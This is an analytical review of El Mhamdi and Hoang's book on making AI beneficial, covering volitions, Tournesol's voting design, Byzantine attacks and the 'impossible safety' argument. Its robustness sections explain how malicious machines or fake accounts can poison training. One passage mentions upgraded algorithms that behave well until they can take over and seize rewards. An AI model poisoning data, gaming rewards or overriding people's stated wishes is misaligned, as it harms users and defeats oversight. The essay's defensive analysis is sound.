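Chapter 16 develops this kind of reasoning into what the authors call "computational moral philosophy". They want moral philosophers to use data and to accept limits from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. A driverless car can't use a moral rule that would take a century to apply, however good the arguments for it. The authors call this "philosophy on a deadline", since engineers will build these systems whether or not philosophers have finished. This is a sensible constraint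 on which rules a machine can follow, but it doesn't determine which of two equally fast rules is right.

### What people would want to want

In chapter 13, El Mhamdi and Hoang argue against basing an AI's goals on the preferences people declare, because those preferences are full of biases and inconsistencies. They want the AI to serve people's *volitions*, meaning what people would want to want if they had better information and had thought more. Hoang's example is someone who prefers to watch a cat video but would prefer to prefer mathematics videos.

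The idea owes most to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, who proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* in 2004. Roughly, he proposed that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, and that it should act where those improved wishes agree. Hoang gives voting a larger role because he thinks people may never agree, and he wants a "virtual democracy" of their better selves.

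Hoang supports this idea with moral history. Attitudes to slavery, homosexuality and the treatment of women have changed enormously, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation with nothing left to correct. That is a good reason to doubt present preferences, but it doesn't give an algorithm a way to identify the mistaken ones. Hoang also describes learning volitions as mostly a prediction problem, which makes it sound easier than it is. Weather forecasts can be checked against the next day's weather, but we never observe what a person's better self would want, so we can't check predictions of it in the same way.

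El Mhamdi and Hoang see a primitive form of extrapolated volition in the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident. They also call it unsatisfactory and limited to a very narrow kind of dilemma, and in chapter 12 they note that its voters were unrepresentative. The comparison makes some sense because researchers fitted a model to each person's choices, which smooths out inconsistencies and extends the person's views to accidents they never considered. But the model does not simulate reflection, so if a person consistently undervalues the old, it will reproduce that bias.

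An obvious objection is that this is paternalistic. A system that serves what people would want to want can overrule what they do want, and somebody has to decide what counts as an improvement. Hoang, for example, hopes we would prefer mathematics videos, and he runs a mathematics channel. He strengthens the objection by admitting that our better selves may desire things that now repel us, and he asks what an algorithm could say to persuade people to accept them. An outside observer would find it difficult to distinguish such persuasion from manipulation.

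No recommendation algorithm is neutral. One that maximises watch time favours a person's urge to keep watching over their wish to go to bed, though nobody asked them which should take priority. Hoang suggests that what people say when asked reflects their volitions better than what they do, so a platform could start by asking. *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021) also cites interviews with people who helped to design a participatory algorithm, a process that left them in charge and that they felt had improved their own ethical judgements.

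This answers the objection for a system that asks people how they want to be helped and lets them change their minds, but not for one that predicts what a much wiser version of a person would want and acts on it over the actual person's protests. The book's case for recommender systems requires the first, more modest approach, and its argument is weakest for the second.

### Hostile data and hostile machines

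All five jobs will run on many machines, because a single computer could crash and leave Alice without rewards. Chapter 15 also covers a harder case, the *Byzantine failure*, in which part of a distributed system sends arbitrary or malicious information. Hoang wants many copies of Bob, Charlie, Dave and Erin, so that a few hacked copies cannot control the result.

El Mhamdi's research shows why copies alone are not enough. In distributed learning, many machines each propose a correction to a shared model, and the simplest way to combine the proposals is to average them. In 2017, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and two colleagues proved that a single Byzantine machine, meaning one that may send arbitrary values, can force the average to any value. Suppose each machine sends one number. If four honest machines send 9, 10, 10 and 11, a fifth can send −540 and bring the average to −100, while the median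 would still be 10. Real corrections are lists of millions of numbers, and taking their median is less straightforward, so researchers have developed other robust rules.

If three of the five machines send −540, the median fails as well. Hoang and colleagues write that no algorithm can protect against a majority of malicious data sources, and that the limits on protection are especially severe when honest sources differ from one another. This is a problem for the roadmap, because people do disagree about vaccines, and a paid troll can pass for a sincere dissenter. A system that represents unusual opinions more faithfully is also more exposed to fake ones.

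Upgrades are risky for the same reason. Hoang describes new algorithms that behave well until they are numerous enough to take over and feed Alice infinite rewards. He has no solution, although he points to work on using many weak algorithms to supervise a stronger one.

### Tournesol

Hoang and colleagues have tried some of this in practice with Tournesol (French for "sunflower"), an open-source platform on which volunteers judge which YouTube videos more people should see. Hoang co-founded it and is its executive director, according to the byline of Hoang's 2026 column *The addictive design of social media under fire from regulators*.

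A contributor picks two videos and moves a slider towards the one that Tournesol should recommend more widely. Contributors can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, including "reliable and not misleading" and "encourages better habits". The main comparison nudges people from preferences towards volitions, because they judge what others should see, not what they feel like watching. A browser extension displays Tournesol's scores and recommendations on YouTube.

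*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that Tournesol has used since September 2023. It learns each contributor's scores with a generalised Bradley-Terry model, puts these scores on a common scale and combines them. The common scale is needed because contributors use the sliders differently. In 2021, for example, one contributor kept them near the middle, while an account named after Hoang's channel pushed them towards the ends. Tournesol now takes up to 100 of its most active trusted contributors as the reference and fits everyone else's scale to theirs.

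Much of the design guards against fake accounts. Contributors gain trust if they have an email address from an institution that is unlikely to hand out thousands of them, or if other contributors vouch for them. Untrusted accounts can still vote, but their combined extra weight on a video cannot exceed 2 plus a tenth of the trusted weight. If 50 fully trusted people have publicly judged a video, a million fake accounts would together count for at most seven people. One fully trusted person's vote can move a video's displayed score by at most about 10 points, on a scale from −100 to 100.

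Tournesol gives each video roughly the score that 20% of the voting weight falls below, rather than the median, to favour videos that most groups find good. Suppose five people score one video 9, 9, 9, 1 and 1, and all give another a 6. Tournesol's rule ranks the second video higher, whereas the median would favour the first. This discourages divisive content, but it also gives a sizeable minority something close to a veto. If a quarter of contributors distrusted vaccines and gave every accurate vaccine video a terrible score, those videos would do badly, however highly everyone else rated them. Tournesol's designers chose the 20% figure, which affects the results as much as many of the votes do.

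By September 2024, over 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons covering more than 35,000 videos, an average of about 19 comparisons per user and 11 per video. These averages overstate how much a typical user contributes, since in 2021 a few people supplied most of the comparisons. The founders also expected young, technically minded men to be overrepresented. In VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, Hoang said that everyone has a stake in what recommenders distribute, whether or not they use social media. But the project has only about one active user for every 200,000 of YouTube's two billion users.

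Tournesol's Chrome extension seems to have stopped growing. ExtScope's *Tournesol Extension* reported about 3,000 users in early June 2026, with no net gain over the week.

Tournesol has shown that a small organisation can run such a system in public, on a server with a four-core processor. In simulations, its scores still correlated with the true ones when many users were hostile. Tournesol has not established whether its recommendations benefit viewers. Hoang and colleagues report praise from several active users, but they did not survey users systematically or measure what viewers learned or believed afterwards. They also listed learning volitions among future improvements. Because Tournesol ranks videos without reinforcement learning, it tests Erin's and Charlie's jobs much more than Bob's and Alice's.

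### How AI companies set their models' values

The roadmap's method of value learning has become standard for chatbots, which were a minor concern in 2019. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025), which the book's two authors wrote with five others, calls learning from comparisons the "workhorse paradigm" for alignment. People choose between two answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains the model to favour the kind they chose, often with the Bradley-Terry formula.

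Training usually has no voting stage. In the general form that Bareilles and colleagues analyse, it adds up all the comparisons without recording who made them. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% the other, the model learns a score gap of about 0.4, the same gap it would learn from one person who chose the first answer 60% of the time. Disagreement between people is therefore treated as noise. Someone who supplies ten times as many comparisons has roughly ten times the influence, which Tournesol's designers tried to prevent.

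The learning stage can also go wrong. Bareilles and colleagues trained six of Meta's Llama models on such comparisons and found that the preferred answer's score sometimes fell. They proved that, under mild assumptions, giving a comparison slightly more weight will not shrink the gap between its two answers, but both answers can still become less likely. For example, if their probabilities go from 30% and 20% to 25% and 10%, the preferred answer's lead grows even though its own probability falls. The 15 points they lose between them go to answers outside the comparison.

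Leading developers also publish the values and behaviour they want from their models, OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution for its Claude models. These documents somewhat resemble volitions, because their writers can think for months about what a model should do, while a person comparing two answers may take a minute. But they mainly reflect the company's own judgement. The company may consult outsiders but keeps the final say, whereas Hoang's Charlie would learn values from the public and combine them by a vote.

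## How was the book received, and what followed from it?

Readers began criticising *Le fabuleux chantier* before El Mhamdi and Hoang had finished writing it. When they posted their outline on the Effective Altruism Forum, they planned to call the book "AI kills", with a subtitle about the "fabulous enterprise" of making AI robustly beneficial. They admitted that "AI kills" was clickbait.

### The working title

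They reasoned that a provocative title would attract a wide audience and so get companies of all kinds to take up AI ethics sooner. They expected many people to misuse the title, but were confident that they could show a calm person in three minutes that it was fair. They also hoped the YouTube example would shift readers' attention from the Terminator to side effects. They worried most that AI safety might become a "political debacle" in which people tore subtle ideas apart.

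One commenter accepted that a milder title would attract fewer readers, but thought they would be better informed and more interested in a sober discussion. The same commenter thought AI safety mostly lacked academic talent, and doubted that it needed to become a hot topic at companies that do no AI research. El Mhamdi and Hoang answered that targeted conversations might not reach enough people, and that they had added a section to chapter 1 apologising for the title. They conceded that this section could only affect people who read the book. That is a large concession, because far more people see a title than open the book, and hardly any of them will spend three minutes discussing it with an author. After another reader remarked that the reply did not justify the title, El Mhamdi and Hoang abandoned the title.

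They did not give up the claim. In the published book's summary, it is badly processed information that "kills".

Another commenter objected to chapter 7, where the authors call the race between AI developers inevitable. The commenter said that telling the public this might fuel the race, and that general readers would probably focus on the political conflict because it is easier to understand than the technical problems. Neither author replied to this in the thread. The objection is partly right, since developers hurry partly because they expect their rivals to hurry. But it is hard to see how people could agree to end the race without discussing it, and a popular book in French was unlikely to change any company's plans.

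A reader named Paul complained that "AI kills" treated AI as a person, when it is only a function that makes predictions from its inputs. The authors agreed that the book should address this, but defended the habit for systems that learn from rewards, because thinking of such a system as pursuing a goal helps people anticipate what it will do. That is a good reason to talk this way when predicting behaviour, but a weaker one when assigning blame, because "AI kills" draws attention away from the people who chose watch time as the objective.

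Paul also wanted more about what AI had done well. The authors pointed to chapter 5, which covers the opportunities in many fields, but admitted they said little about how the world had improved overall. They were trying not to upset readers who already had a negative view of AI.

### Coverage in the press

In October 2019 *Usbek & Rica*, a French magazine about the future, interviewed Hoang about building ethics into algorithms and making them more transparent. In an excerpt that Kaufmann posted online, Hoang argues that some digital companies have no business model. His example is Instagram, which he thinks seeks only as many users as possible, so that attention has replaced profit as the goal.

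This is wrong about Instagram, which makes its money by selling its users' attention to advertisers. The mistake matters for the book's proposals, because giving the recommender a better objective may reduce the company's revenue and give its shareholders a reason to object. The change would cost little if the company merely happened to chase attention. Hoang was more perceptive about his own work. He said he took no advertising money from his YouTube channel, but that a bigger audience brings contracts and makes it much easier to write a book.

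The authors launched the book at EPFL on 28 November 2019. In EPFL's article about it, they focus on algorithms already in use, and El Mhamdi says there is no need to invoke "far-fetched, sophisticated AI" to talk about urgency. He also complains that computer scientists leave the ethical dilemmas to ethicists, who call them questions for computer science. Hoang tries to recruit young researchers to work on these problems, which he calls fascinating and more urgent than improving performance.

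Five months later, on 27 April 2020, a Swiss public radio programme discussed the book. The listing by Avis d'experts emphasises superintelligence instead. The book covers both subjects, but EPFL's article reflects their proportions better. Only one of the five chapters on urgency concerns human-level AI, and the thesis does not depend on it. The listing shows how easily discussion of the subject returns to the Terminator, even without a provocative title.

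The known coverage of the book consists of an interview with one author, an article by the authors' employer and a radio programme. The sharpest criticism came from forum users who had seen only an outline. Searches of the general web, of *Le Monde*'s computing blog Binaire and of AFIS, a French association that promotes scientific information, found no signed review, though reviews may exist in print or on French science and philosophy channels. The known coverage is too limited to call the book influential.

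### The authors' own channels

El Mhamdi and Hoang did much of the promotion themselves. Hoang's channel, Science4All, gave them a bigger audience than most first-time writers on AI safety could expect. The channel kept growing, and had more than 200,000 subscribers according to Hoang's later biography for a doctoral school. In early 2020 he also spoke at the AMLD conference under the book's English title. According to Hoang's summary in *The fabulous endeavor* (2020), the talk followed the order of the book, from YouTube's recommender to the technical challenge and then a roadmap of more tractable problems.

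The two authors also belonged to a group called Robustly Beneficial, which met regularly at EPFL and produced a podcast, a series of talks and a wiki. The wiki is the group's most direct attempt to act on the book's third thesis, that all sorts of talents should help. It has fifteen pages on how different groups of people can contribute, including mathematicians, economists, journalists, doctors, teachers and newcomers. Most of the wiki's pages were still unfinished when its editors wrote the introduction, and there is no count of how many people went on to contribute.

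EPFL promised an English edition for 2020, and the wiki's editors later described it as pending. It probably never came out. Hoang's biography, written after Tournesol launched, lists his book on Bayesianism under its English title, *The Equation of Knowledge*, but lists *Le fabuleux chantier* only under its French title. English speakers therefore have to rely mostly on the forum outline, Hoang's roadmap and the authors' research papers.

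### El Mhamdi at Google

In chapter 7 the authors urged companies such as Google and Facebook to organise and coordinate research on AI ethics, and to share their ethical dilemmas and perhaps some of their code. They told a forum reader that the companies had, in a sense, already started.

El Mhamdi later worked at Google while holding a post at the École Polytechnique. During that time, he and Hoang wrote part of their paper on Goodhart's law, which includes a paragraph about platforms that optimise for clicks and watch time. In a footnote to the 2024 version, they write that the paper stalled at Google because this paragraph mentioned YouTube, which Google owns and which was the book's main example. They say some of the main reviewers in charge of "sensitive topics" would have accepted the paragraph if it had named only other platforms.

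This is one side's account, but it is specific and first-hand, and it fits what was publicly known. After a dispute over a paper by Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, Dave and Dastin of Reuters described the company's extra review of research on sensitive topics. Jeff Dean, a senior Google executive, said Gebru's paper dwelt on potential harms without discussing efforts to address them. He also said Google was improving its review process because too many checks could become "cumbersome".

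The evidence about a second paper, *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, is weaker. In a note of the same name, Bjarnason (2023) wrote that the paper's authors were "apparently" forced to tone down the first version while they worked at Google, and restored it after leaving. In a passage reposted under the title *Google Bard is a glorious reinvention of black-hat SEO spam and keyword-stuffing*, the writer claims that Google's attempt to censor the paper eventually led El Mhamdi to leave. Both accounts are second-hand. Bjarnason also writes as if all the authors had worked for Google, but five of the eight give EPFL as their affiliation.

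In *Google's ethics is alarming*, a forum post that accompanied one of his videos, Hoang accused Google of going after employees who raised ethical concerns and called this "a worst-case scenario in terms of AI Safety governance". The book had suggested that a monopoly would have better incentives to invest in safety. Hoang now thought that the company building the most sophisticated AIs was putting performance first, and that social and legal pressure was nowhere near enough to slow the race down.

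The replies resembled the dispute over the title. One commenter called the video sensationalist and objected that Hoang said Google had fired Gebru, when Google's position was that she had offered to resign. Another pointed out that he had left out Google's reasons, including its complaint that Gebru's paper ignored recent work on reducing bias and its allegation that another researcher, Margaret Mitchell, had shared company correspondence with outsiders. These omissions weaken the video's account of the two departures, but they matter less to his broader point that no outsider could audit Google's models before the company deployed them.

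### From steering AI to a moratorium

The clearest change from the book came in the paper that Bjarnason had noted, *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani et al., 2022, revised 2023), which Hoang co-wrote. It argues that nobody can build a large model that is both highly accurate and secure. To be accurate, the model must memorise huge amounts of data from users. Some of that data is private, the users disagree with one another, and some of them are fake. Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019 alone.

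Part of the argument is a theorem about the averaging step in training, which malicious users can distort. Suppose five people each send a number and one of them is malicious. Four send −10 and one sends 10. If the malicious person sent the 10, the honest average is −10. If the malicious person sent one of the −10s, the honest average is −5. An algorithm receives the same five numbers either way, so whatever it answers, it will be off by at least 2.5 in one of the two cases. In general, if f of N people are malicious and honest values can lie up to Δ from zero, no algorithm can guarantee an error below

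fΔ / (N − f)

The error therefore grows with the share of malicious users and with how much honest users can disagree. For a model with a trillion parameters and one malicious user in a thousand, El-Mhamdi and colleagues calculate that the squared error cannot be guaranteed to fall below about a million. Spread over a trillion parameters, that is a typical error of 0.001 each, while the honest values are of the order of 1. So the theorem shows that some error is unavoidable, but not that it is dangerous. An attacker might still do damage by pushing many small errors in a harmful direction, and the authors consider one malicious user in a thousand extremely optimistic.

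They also doubt that companies can find the remaining problems by testing. Every day, 15% of Google searches have never been made before, so testers cannot anticipate what users will ask. On YouTube, a search for "climate change" brought up scientific videos, while "climate manipulation" brought up mostly unscientific ones. An auditor who tried only the first search would have seen no problem.

At the end of the paper, El Mhamdi and colleagues call for a moratorium on deploying large models, because they think companies are releasing and selling them too early and too fast. In chapter 5 of the book, El Mhamdi and Hoang had doubted that anyone could greatly slow AI down and preferred to steer it. The two positions are compatible, strictly speaking, because research could continue under such a moratorium. But the paper also undermines the hope that developers will adopt safety measures voluntarily,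 because a company that gives up a lot of accuracy for security will fall behind its rivals.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues repeat much of the book's case unchanged, including its 70% figure for YouTube and its use of the Rohingya genocide as an example of the danger. They estimate that if only 1% of recommendations concern vaccination, climate change or mental health, tens of millions a day are potentially life-endangering. This estimate includes every recommendation on those subjects, even the accurate ones. They also cite the book in a passage on "mute news", their term for matters critical to people's safety that get too little coverage, such as COVID-19 in March 2020.

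*La dictature des algorithmes* ("the dictatorship of algorithms"; Hoang and Fourquet, 2024), Hoang's next book on the subject, had a darker title. According to the blurb, the 368-page book, published by Tallandier, addresses the civilisational issue of the century, and dangerous algorithms have controlled our attention for a decade while we look the other way. Even allowing for a blurb's exaggeration, this contrasts strikingly with 2019, when El Mhamdi and Hoang worked to convey excitement about what they considered perhaps the most stimulating enterprise humanity would ever take on. Hoang was still writing about the subject in 2026, in a column on regulators' action against the addictive design of social media.
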